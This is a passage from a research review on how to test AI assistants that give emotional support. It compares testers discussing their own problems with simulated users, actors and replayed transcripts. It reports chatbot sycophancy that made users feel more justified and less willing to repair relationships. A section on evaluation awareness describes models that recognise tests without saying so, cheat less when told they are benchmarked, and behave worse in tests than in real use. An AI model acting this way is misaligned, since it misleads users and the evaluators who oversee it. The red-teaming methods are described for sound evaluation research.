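In all three experiments, participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and how good the replies were. The score for willingness to repair combined questions about apologising, making things better and changing their own behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with disapproving ones.

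| Outcome | First vignette experiment (804 people) | Second vignette experiment (801 people) | Live chat about own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Every effect had the same direction in the vignettes as in the live chat. The vignettes alone would have shown that sycophantic replies make people feel more justified, less inclined to apologise and more pleased with the assistant. The live chat added evidence that this happens when people are talking about something they really did. People's preference for sycophantic replies also causes problems when testers have to judge their own sessions.

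The smaller live effects do not establish that people are harder to sway about their own lives, because the live and vignette experiments differed in many other ways. The vignettes concerned people whom a crowd had judged to be in the wrong. For the live chat, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing anyone. A disapproving reply has less force when the user may have done nothing wrong. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the methods in more detail.

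Participants in the live chat could also argue back, whereas those in the vignette experiments could only read one reply. Over eight rounds, the chatbot had more time to persuade participants, but they were also more likely to notice that it always took the same side. Because the conflicts were in the past, some participants may already have apologised or decided never to.

The samples also differed. The researchers recruited 1,713 people for the live chat and screened out 881 who had not been through something very similar to one of four situations, such as excluding someone. Those who remained seem to have started with a better opinion of their own conduct. Based on the published differences and percentages, people who talked to the disapproving chatbot still rated how right they were at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.3 for people who read a disapproving reply in the first vignette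 experiment. That left less room for sycophancy to raise the rating.

The effect on feeling in the right was 0.52 points smaller in the second vignette experiment than in the first, and the live effect was smaller by another 0.52 points. So a gap of this size can appear even when both groups are imagining someone else's problem.

A matched experiment could isolate the role of realness. One participant would discuss a conflict of their own with the chatbot. Another would read that participant's account and play the same person in a conversation with the same chatbot, for the same number of rounds. If the effect was still smaller for the people discussing their own conflicts, realness would be the most likely explanation.

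Neither the live chat nor the vignettes included a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral assistant for comparison, the results show how much the effects of approving and disapproving assistants differed, but not which assistant moved people further from what they already believed.

### Why transcripts are not enough

Someone reading the transcripts blind could have spotted some of this sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But that reader could not have seen how strongly participants felt they were in the right at the end.

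In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues more broadly against judging mental health safety from transcripts alone. Two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and open to other views and the other is agitated and fixed on a single idea. Psychiatrists sometimes find that the patients at highest risk say the least, while someone whose thoughts seem wildly disordered may be no danger to anyone. Harm can also develop without a single unsafe reply, as when a person loses sleep, can't stop using the chatbot or withdraws from other people.

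Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people directly, after a short conversation, how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to carry on. Researchers could later ask how the person slept that night and what they did afterwards. An actor could only guess at the answers, which is the clearest reason to use people with real problems. The article is a viewpoint and does not test whether such answers predict harm. It also recommends collecting transcripts that patients donate and linking them to health records, which would provide evidence about real users without asking testers to disclose anything.

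People's own reports can also mislead. If a chatbot persuades someone of something false, they will sincerely report feeling certain and may count the conversation as a success. In the live chat, people who became more sure of themselves also rated the replies higher. Comparing a tester's answers from before and after the session is therefore much more informative than asking whether the session did any harm.

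### What people did with the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own problems with health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies or interests. Participants answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the follow-up.

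Among people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% did so. High-stakes advice was about as likely to be followed as trivial advice. Acted problems cannot show how stakes affect whether people follow advice, because a tester cannot take an invented character's new job or leave an invented husband.

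However, these figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and advice to try a new recipe is easy to follow. Only the difference between the groups, about 16 percentage points, can reasonably be attributed to discussing a personal problem with an assistant instructed to advise on it.

The mood results support Morrin's point on a small scale. Luettgau and colleagues used a second AI model to check every reply and replace harmful ones before participants saw them. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages. People who had discussed a personal problem still felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had discussed hobbies, though the difference had gone by the follow-up. Searching the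 transcripts for bad advice would not have revealed this dip in mood. The dip was not necessarily harm, because thinking about a personal problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

Two to three weeks after the conversation, about 6–8% of participants in each group had clearly worsened on a short measure of depression or anxiety, or had crossed the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were much the same in the hobby group, whose members had only talked about their interests. Without this control group, it would have looked as if AI advice might have harmed more than a hundred people. If an own-case tester reports feeling worse two weeks after a session, the assistant may have had nothing to do with it.

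The results weakly suggest that personal details matter. When GPT-4o had participants' background information and their answers to questions about the problem, 77.7% of them followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Their well-being at follow-up was also slightly better. The researchers assigned this access at random, so the information itself probably made the difference. But a well-written persona could supply just as much information, so the result supports giving the assistant more detail whether or not the problem is real.

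In the trial, participants had one short conversation with a filtered model, and most were not in crisis. Longer use is harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, but only 439 completed a second survey about a year later. The paper links sustained companionship with the chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with other people. Users were not randomly assigned to the app, however, so people who were already becoming isolated may have used it more.

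## How simulated users and replayed transcripts compare

Each tester has only so many problems to bring, and organisers can't reasonably ask someone in danger to take part. Evaluators who need hundreds of conversations, or conversations about psychosis or suicide, often use simulated users or replayed transcripts. Neither shows exactly what a person with the problem would have written to the assistant being tested.

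### How a simulated-user test works

A typical test uses three language models. The first is the assistant being tested, the second plays the user from a written description, and the third, the judge, reads and scores the conversation.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a test called SIM-VAIL that defines each simulated user by a vulnerability and an intent. The five vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which includes a strong fear of abandonment. The six intents are what a user might want from the chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief, permission for something risky, or closeness to the chatbot itself. A bereaved man who wants the chatbot to agree that his father's death was his fault would roughly fit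 the depressed user who seeks agreement.

Pairing the vulnerabilities with the intents gives 30 profiles. Running each profile three times with each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations. The model playing the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also told to plan messages that suited the profile and were likely to trigger a safety failure. SIM-VAIL is therefore closer to automated red teaming than to simulated help-seeking. A conversation ended when this model marked the chatbot as having failed, or after ten exchanges. The judge then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as encouraging dependence or playing down symptoms.

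*VERA-MH* tests only how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, wrote its 100 personas with clinicians. Thirty personas have a high risk of suicide, thirty a medium risk, thirty a low risk and ten none. The developers assigned other characteristics at random, including age, social isolation and willingness to disclose. They recommend two conversations per persona, each with at most 30 turns.

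The VERA-MH judge works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five areas, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them and guided the user to human care. Each question describes one failure, and the worst failures come first. A "yes" settles the rating for that area and the judge moves to the next, so a chatbot earns the top rating only if the judge answers "no" to every question. Developers can see the first question their chatbot failed in each area, but not any later ones. Belli and colleagues report that clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77 (1 would be perfect), and that the judge agreed with clinicians about as well.

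They decided against having people act as the users because playing a suicidal user raises ethical questions, is expensive and does not scale. Sessions in which testers discuss their own suicidal thoughts would be even harder to justify.

### What 810 simulated conversations found

Weilnhammer and colleagues found concerning behaviour in most of the chatbots. Scores for this behaviour were highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD, and rose as conversations went on. The chatbots showed significantly less of it with simulated users who had the same six intents but no mental health problem. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. None of the nine is a current model, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest.

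Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Anthropic's models had also played the users and judged the conversations, the researchers retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, and they concluded that favouritism did not explain its lead. But the other chatbots' scores still came from Claude as judge, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

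Simulated users also allowed an experiment that nobody could run with a person, because people can't simply forget a reply they have already read. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, let the conversation continue, and compared the result with a second continuation that kept the original reply. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the safer one, and the difference lasted for at least five more exchanges. It was modest, at about 0.4 points, but it suggests that one bad reply makes others more likely.

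Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", since 30 profiles cannot represent everyone with a mental illness. The term is reasonable if it means that more kinds of failure exist than they found. However, the results do not set a minimum for how often ordinary users meet failures, because the simulated users were trying to cause them.

Both tests also reach the chatbots through a programming interface instead of the public app, so they leave out whatever the company has added to the app, such as safety filters, its own system prompt or a memory of earlier conversations. An own-case tester who uses the app tests all of these together. VERA-MH is also limited to English conversations, and its personas mostly reflect life in the United States. Anyone can download the personas, so a developer could train a chatbot to do well on them.

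### Simulated customers are too easy to help

How far these results apply to people depends on whether simulated users behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on τ-bench, a standard customer service test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer on the test's 165 tasks, and ran 31 different simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

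The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. The simulated customers tended to give their names, order numbers and dates at once, while people left things out and the agent had to ask. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. People complained more when things went wrong, whereas simulators more often suggested another approach.

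Simulators were also too positive when they rated the agent. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher marks than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. An evaluator who asks a simulated user how the conversation felt will probably get too favourable an answer.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance to real people into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, so better instructions may not easily fix this.

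Each human participant in this study played a customer described in a written task, so the study compared simulated users with people acting a role, not with real customers. The simulated users differed even from the actors, but the study did not test how much either group would differ from someone who had really missed a flight.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied real users, though not distressed ones, in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of people's real chats with AI assistants. They extracted the user's goal from each conversation and gave it to 24 simulators. A language model then described how the user behaved in every conversation, real or simulated, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

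If P is the share of real conversations in each cluster and Q the share of simulated ones, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all the clusters, and it grows as P moves away from the average, M. Two identical sets of behaviour have a divergence of zero. Two sets of real users scored close to zero, at 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing.

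When Gemini simulated users on coding tasks, it failed to reproduce the terse, businesslike messages that real users write, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they mostly leave out. Part of the measured gap may arise because the simulators talked to a different assistant than the real users did, but that seems unlikely to explain all the pleasantries.

Many of the simulators also behaved similarly. If an assistant appears safe in tests with five of them, that is weaker evidence than five independent tests would provide, since all five may leave out the same kinds of user.

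### From customers to people in distress

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations, so applying them to emotional support is an inference. But the same habits could mislead testers there. A cooperative simulated mourner might explain in his first message that his father died in March, that he sleeps badly and that he blames himself, so an assistant that never asks questions would appear to understand him well. A real mourner might type only "cant sleep again" and wait for a reply.

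There is some direct evidence that simulated clients are too cooperative as well. In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot for young people with depression by having GPT-4o play 48 clients. They based the clients on case descriptions from a university clinic and varied traits such as depression severity and attitude to chatbots. Ten psychotherapists, eight of them still in training, read the conversations.

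The therapists rated the clients' authenticity at 3.75 out of 7 on average. They found the symptoms and life stories believable, but thought the clients were "too willing to accept suggestions" and resisted very little. One therapist said real patients usually begin by saying they don't enjoy anything. Clients who disliked mental health chatbots seemed more authentic (4.16 on average) than those who liked them (3.30).

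The therapists gave 44 of the 48 conversations the highest mark for safety, but a chatbot has few chances to make a mistake with a depressed client who likes its first suggestion. Several therapists doubted that it could handle someone severely depressed and self-destructive.

An adversarial test such as SIM-VAIL could have the opposite bias, because its simulated users are instructed to look for failures and may press harder or more skilfully than most people would. So a simulated test can make an assistant look better or worse than it would with real users, depending on the simulator's instructions.

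### What realism should mean

SIM-VAIL's simulated users were rated much more realistic than Kuhlmeier and colleagues' clients. Twenty-seven clinicians gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% of 488 exchanges clearly artificial. The newer model may have been better at imitating people. But the clinicians also rated individual exchanges, while Kuhlmeier and colleagues' psychotherapists read whole sessions and compared the clients with real patients. A client who agrees to everything for an hour is unrealistic, even if each "yes, I could try that" is believable on its own.

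Belli and colleagues make a more basic objection to such ratings, including those that clinicians gave their own simulated conversations: it is unclear what the gold standard for realism should be. Clinicians are probably most familiar with talk therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist, so a message that seems abrupt to a therapist may be what a chatbot user would write. The missing resistance in Kuhlmeier and colleagues' study could be partly the same problem, since someone who dislikes a chatbot's suggestion may close the app instead of arguing.

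Belli and colleagues had to guess how real users behave when they developed VERA-MH. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed them to match their persona's writing style and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many then left in apparent frustration. That seems more lifelike, but only a comparison with real conversations could show whether people leave at the same points.

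For most purposes, the best standard would be conversations that ordinary users have already had with assistants about their own problems. Sessions in which testers discuss their own problems come close, but differ because the testers know that somebody will study the result.

Realistic wording from a simulated user would not show whether a conversation did any harm. Steenstra and colleagues object to human actors because the conversation does not really affect them, and that objection applies to a language model too. When their software reports that a simulated patient has become more hopeless, the report is based on a theory of how patients react to what a therapist tells them. This is a useful prediction about where people might come to harm, but it needs checking against how real people respond.

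### When testers write as themselves

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) first used personas to automate red teaming without simulating a whole conversation. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request in a public collection the way a particular person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, might phrase it. GPT-4o, given a separate prompt, also judged whether the target model's answer was unsafe. Adding personas to an existing automated method produced more successful attacks, although the gain depended on the persona.

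The researchers then gave the tool to 11 people who work on AI in industry and let them write personas themselves. Some wrote in the first person and others in the third. They were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when they wrote in the first person.

A first-person persona can still be fictional, and 11 people is a small group, so this is only a hint about own-case sessions, though a plausible one. A man who will make an invented mourner say terrible things about a dead father may not want to type them about his own. If so, own-case sessions will tend to miss failures that appear only after a user has written something shameful or extreme. Simulated users can be made to write such things, which is a good reason to use them for the worst cases.

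### Replaying a real client's messages

The Brown researchers, whose counsellors also held the self-counselling sessions, replayed transcripts because they distrusted the alternatives. *Therapy as an NLP Task* argues that both researchers posing as clients and language models introduce their own assumptions. One earlier study had assumed that a simulated client from Pakistan living in the United States would struggle to communicate with their family. That difficulty may be common, but a particular client might not have it.

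The researchers started with 27 sessions in which human peer counsellors had helped clients by text. After their sessions, the clients had agreed in writing to let the service publish the transcripts. Two researchers read each session and picked out the client's main messages about the event and their thoughts, feelings and actions. They gave GPT-4 the counsellors' final CBT prompt, sent it the first of these messages, waited for its reply, and then sent the next message that fitted. For example, when GPT-4 asked how a worry about a new job made the client feel, they sent the client's original answer, "worried and stressed". Three psychologists then read the human and chatbot versions without knowing which was which.

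Replaying a transcript is difficult when the new assistant does not ask what the original counsellor asked. One client wrote that "the time frame for training is 3 more years than I expected". The human counsellor repeated the figure in surprise, and the client explained that they had already planned for four years, so the training would take seven. GPT-4 did not follow up on the remark, so the researchers left out the explanation and continued the session without it.

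Leaving out the client's explanation was probably the best choice available. Sending it anyway would have made GPT-4 look better informed than it deserved. But the transcript cannot show whether the client would have volunteered the explanation a few messages later or been hurt that such a large setback drew no reaction.

Replay is also unfair to an assistant that asks better questions than the original counsellor. If GPT-4 had asked what the client would have to give up during those seven years, the transcript might not have contained an answer to send back. Testers can use replay to penalise an assistant for failing to probe, but they often cannot see what good probing would have brought out.

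*Therapy as an NLP Task* acknowledges that the same clients would probably have answered the chatbot differently. The psychologists had scored every session on a standard scale of CBT skill, but for this reason the researchers did not report the scores and relied on the psychologists' comments instead. Those comments are more reliable when they describe the chatbot's own messages, where a reader can see that it lectured or ignored something important. No one knows whether the client would have gone quiet, objected or left, because the person who wrote the client's messages never received the chatbot's replies.

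Replay works best for judging one reply at a time, or the first few replies in a conversation. It is also easy to repeat, since every assistant can receive the same words. However, the Brown transcripts are public, and developers may have trained newer models on them, which could inflate those models' results.

### Whether the assistant can tell that it is in a test

Even a lifelike conversation could mislead an evaluator if the assistant recognises it as a test and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that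 let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that it was in one of their simulated conversations. This is only weak evidence that none did, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the figures for Opus 4.6 suggest.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with a task on which models tend to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.

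In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour a good deal: a correct description improved it, and an incorrect one made it worse. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the two results may not conflict.

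Both studies concern agents doing tasks, but a similar effect in emotional support would be easy to miss. If an assistant guesses that a conversation about a dead father is a test of whether it gives out a crisis number, it may offer the number at once to a man who only wanted to talk about a birthday. An evaluator might score this as careful or clumsy, but either way would learn little about how the assistant treats mourners who don't seem to be testing it.

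Real cases probably look less like tests. They contain odd details that serve no purpose, and they rarely build to a crisis within ten messages. In Mehri and colleagues' study, a simple classifier using descriptions of users' behaviour could tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator and the task. An assistant might notice some of the same differences, although the study did not test this.

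Assistants can also recognise own-case sessions as tests. A tester who repeats a claim three times to see whether the assistant gives in, or who retells a story with one detail changed to an assistant with a memory, is behaving like an evaluator. To find out whether using real problems makes a test harder to recognise, researchers would have to measure how often the same assistant suspects a test in own-case sessions, in simulated ones and in ordinary users' conversations. The rate in ordinary conversations is essential as a baseline, because if a model suspects a test in half of its everyday conversations about grief, a rate of 50% in a simulated test doesn't show that the simulation is poor. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is a step towards this, but it measured agents' success on tasks.

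### Comparing the four sources

The table compares the four sources of the user's side of the conversation. Most entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, because few studies have measured more than one source.

| Source | Realism | Repeatability | Coverage of rare crises | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own case | Real facts and reactions, from someone who knows it is a test | Low: the first session changes the tester | Poor: organisers should not seek out people in crisis | High: recruitment, testers' time and support | Highest for the tester |
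| Acted persona | Varies with the brief and the acting | Moderate: several people can play the same brief | Good, if the writer understands the crisis | High: testers' time and training | Moderate: upsetting material |
| Simulated user | Plausible message by message, but often too cooperative | High: evaluators can rerun and rewind conversations | Broad, but hard to check against real crises | Low, once the personas and judge exist | Low |
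| Replayed transcript | Real words, but no reaction to the new assistant | Very high: the same words every time | Limited to crises that people have agreed to share | Low to run; selecting messages takes time | Low for testers; some risk to the writer's privacy |

Belli and colleagues estimate that a full VERA-MH evaluation of one company's chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026, including the judging. By comparison, Kuhlmeier and colleagues paid ten psychotherapists €30 each, or €300 in all, just to read and discuss 48 conversations. Neither figure includes the clinicians' work designing the test.

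### A design for a head-to-head study

Zhou and colleagues' study is a good model for a direct comparison, because the tasks and the agent stayed the same while the users changed. A version for emotional support would need people with real problems as well as actors and simulators. It could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who have a problem that upsets them but does not put them in danger. Each person writes a one-page account of it before the test.
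2. Each person discusses the problem with one of two assistants, which the researchers choose at random. The assistants are identical except that one has a mild flaw built in, such as an instruction never to ask follow-up questions.
3. An actor reads the account and plays its writer in a conversation with the same assistant.
4. A language model receives the same account and plays the writer too, several times over.
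5. With the writer's permission, the researchers replay the messages from the own-case session to the other assistant.
6. Blind readers score all the transcripts. The people with real problems also answer questions about their mood and beliefs before and after, and the actors try to guess those answers.

Because the researchers know which assistant has the built-in flaw, they can check which source best separates it from the sound one. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a source that reported more failures was more sensitive or just producing false alarms. They should also list the failures that appeared in only one source and record how often the assistant's reasoning mentioned a test.

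Each tester should talk to only one assistant, since the first conversation could change how they feel about the problem. The blind readers may recognize some replayed conversations, because a replayed client who answers the wrong question is easy to spot. Sessions in which testers discuss their own problems should not automatically be treated as the standard, so the researchers would also need conversations that ordinary users had already held and chose to donate. They could then see which source came closest to these in length, tone and how much people disclosed at the start.

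The study would have to be fairly large. If a failure occurred in 20% of sessions about testers' own problems and 10% of acted ones, researchers would need about 200 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would still learn little about rare events. If a crisis arises in one session in a thousand, there is about an 82% chance that 200 sessions will contain none.

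For that reason, the other sources would still be needed even if own-case sessions did well. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area and reporting whether the ranking holds. The same division would suit emotional support. Simulated users could cover dangerous situations and a large number of assistants, while own-case sessions could check a sample of the everyday problems that people can safely bring, such as grief, quarrels and trouble at work.

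## Choosing testers and cases, and how far the results generalise

The organiser of own-case sessions has to decide who will test the assistant, which problems they may bring, whether a problem must be over, and how serious it may be. Choices that make a session more realistic often make it riskier for the tester or harder to compare with other sessions.

### Who holds the sessions

The Brown counsellors were well prepared to spot a badly run session. Accounts of how long they trained differ, but *Therapy as an NLP Task* puts it at 25 to 40 hours. This training also made them unlike most users. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that people who can interpret a model's output can also change their prompts to improve it, as most of the counsellors did. One psychologist in the study worried that someone skilled at prompting could steer a chatbot into giving the answers they wanted. An expert's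 session may therefore go differently from a beginner's session about the same problem.

Members of the public are closer to ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues recruited participants for their live chat on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $4 for about 20 minutes. Testers like these can report that a reply hurt them or changed their mind, but they may not know when a therapist would have asked about suicide. Organisers can recruit both kinds of tester and report their results separately to show whether the experts noticed failures that the public missed.

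People who have lived with a diagnosed condition can probably tell from experience which advice is useless on a bad day. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with clinically diagnosed depression while they tried Zenny, a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers wanted people who had learned to manage their symptoms, and some had lived with their diagnosis for decades. Such testers may cope with useless advice better than someone who has just become depressed for the first time.

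Employees are the easiest testers to find, although they may feel pressure to volunteer and often know the product too well to use it as a customer would.

### Which problems they may bring

The simplest rule is to let testers choose which problems to bring, as the Brown counsellors could. The main advantage is that testers bring problems the organiser did not think of, and Yoo and colleagues' study provides a small example. They gave participants four set situations because questions drawn from participants' own lives could be unpredictable and distressing: setting goals, telling someone they trust about their depression, leaving the house regularly, and changing therapist. But participants could also ask Zenny their own questions, and they asked nine in total. Three were about medication, which none of the four situations covered. One person asked how to know when to start taking an SSRI,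 a common type of antidepressant, and a wrong answer to that could do real damage.

Free choice also makes assistants hard to compare, because one may get easier problems than another. Organisers can reduce this risk by assigning testers to assistants at random, but with only a few testers, the problems could still be much harder for one assistant than another.

### Past problems and current ones

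A current problem is usually more realistic, because people mostly ask for advice about things they have yet to settle. The tester can also act on the advice and report what happened. The disadvantage is that the problem is still there when the session ends. In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, some university students did CBT exercises on worksheets. One was frustrated while studying for a test, did an exercise on the spot and found the strategies useful. Another felt stressed afterwards "because I know it's still a problem". Neither was talking to an AI, but a conversation with an assistant could easily have the same effects.

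Past problems are safer to use because it is often too late to follow bad advice. The tester also knows how things turned out, and can judge whether the advice would have made them worse. But people describe a problem differently in hindsight. A woman whose sister has since forgiven her will probably describe their quarrel more calmly than she would have on the night, so the assistant will be replying to a calmer person.

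A past problem can also become current again. Someone who hears that they were right all along may ring a former friend to say so. Cheng and colleagues told their chatbots not to suggest any action or message unless the participant asked about one. This instruction probably lowers the risk, and adding it did not compromise an experiment about how sycophancy affects people very much. But if someone evaluating an existing product adds it, they are testing a different assistant from the one the public uses.

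### How serious a problem may be

An assistant's failures matter most when the problem is serious, which is also when exposing a tester to them is hardest to justify. Yoo and colleagues excluded crises from their study because they considered current chatbots unable to handle them. One participant still became agitated while discussing difficult feelings about family members.

Organisers can borrow a screening method from mental health programmes. *The added benefit of including cognitive coping in brief psychosocial interventions* describes single-session online workshops for veterans and family members in Ukraine. Participants answered two questions about whether they had thought of harming themselves or someone else in the past month. If either answer was anything other than "none", a provider contacted them within 24 hours for a full safety assessment. An organiser could ask the same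 questions before an own-case session and exclude anyone who doesn't answer "none" to both, but only if someone qualified is ready to contact those people and assess their safety.

The two questions are about the tester, so the organiser should ask a separate one about the problem. A tester with no thoughts of harm may still be deciding whether to leave a violent partner, and one bad reply could influence that decision. The organiser could ask, "If you followed bad advice about this tonight, could you undo it next week?" If the answer is no, the tester should bring a different problem.

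Testers could bring more serious problems if they were supervised more closely. *Therapy as an NLP Task* describes a clinical trial of a therapy chatbot in which researchers checked every reply for inappropriate content and contacted participants to correct it. This would be too expensive for most product tests. It also gave participants a safeguard that users of an unsupervised chatbot lack.

### Cued recall

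Cued recall is a compromise between free choice and a written character. The organiser shows people common situations and asks whether they have been through something similar. Cheng and colleagues used it in their live chat, as follows:

1. Each person read short examples of four kinds of conflict. In one, somebody had kept a party small and not invited a sibling, who was hurt.
2. After each example, they answered a broader question about how familiar such situations were to them.
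3. The researchers kept only people who answered "very similar" for at least one example.
4. They picked one of each person's matching situations at random, while keeping the numbers for the four kinds about equal.
5. The person described their own version and then discussed it with the chatbot.

The researchers wanted ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. This design also keeps the range of conflicts narrow without restricting the conversation. The examples help people remember a suitable conflict, and the low stakes make very sensitive disclosures less likely.

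Recruitment is the main burden. The screening removed about half of the people who signed up, so an organiser using the same procedure should expect to screen about two people for every tester. The researchers paid people for their screening time, which was fair and reduced the incentive to make up a conflict, but people still earned more if they claimed to have had one. An attention check removed another 32 people, though it could not show whether anyone's story was true.

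The cues also limit what a test can find. All four of Cheng and colleagues' questions described someone who meant well or hurt another person by accident. None obviously suited people who had been deliberately cruel or had themselves been wronged. This may partly explain why participants in the live chat thought fairly well of their own conduct even after a disapproving chatbot criticised it.

An organiser could write cues for other kinds of trouble, such as a bereavement cue that describes two relatives disagreeing about a funeral reading. The man who lost his father in March might then recall an argument with his aunt about the music. That argument would be easy to compare with other testers' arguments and fairly safe to discuss, but it would leave out the year he and his father did not speak. Cued recall therefore suits comparisons between assistants, while free choice is better for finding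 unexpected failures.

### Diaries of existing use

An organiser can also study people who already take their problems to an assistant. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 adults in the United States who were using chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight participants kept a diary for four weeks, noting which chatbot they had used, why, and what happened in the conversation. Sharing transcripts was optional. The researchers interviewed all 18 participants at the start and eight again at the end.

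This adds no new exposure to an assistant, because the conversations would have taken place anyway. It can also reveal changes that a single session cannot. Most participants had started by using a chatbot for tasks such as work, study or planning, and moved on to personal matters so gradually that many didn't notice. One noticed the shift only after wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" An own-case session misses this shift because it starts with the personal problem. Participants also described becoming dependent on the chatbot and having only their own side of a dispute confirmed, both of which can build up over weeks.

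However, the researchers did not control which assistant participants used, what problem they brought to it or when. Participants' accounts of a chatbot may depend on which version they had and what it remembered about them. Eight diaries are too few to estimate how common their experiences are. The study also included only people who already used a chatbot every week, and who had presumably found something in it they liked, so it excluded anyone who tried one after a funeral, got a terrible reply and never went back.

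### Whom the method misses

Any sensible severity rule excludes people in acute crisis, so evidence about them has to come from simulated users or donated transcripts.

People who will not disclose their problems are harder to account for, because nobody knows what they left out. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants felt no shame when using a chatbot but could not help feeling judged by real people, even when they weren't judging her. Another told a chatbot things she would not necessarily tell friends or family. People who use an assistant to keep a problem private are unlikely to bring it to a session that an organiser will read. Organisers could let testers keep their transcripts private and report only what went wrong, as the Brown counsellors did in their meetings. Testers might then bring more private problems, but nobody could check their reports.

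Untrained testers may also miss a bad reply and so report a good session. Trained testers may notice it but correct the assistant too early, as the Brown counsellors may have done. Researchers could ask trained testers to note a mistake privately and carry on as if they hadn't seen it, if the testers' own problem is minor enough, although they would then be partly acting.

### A coverage grid

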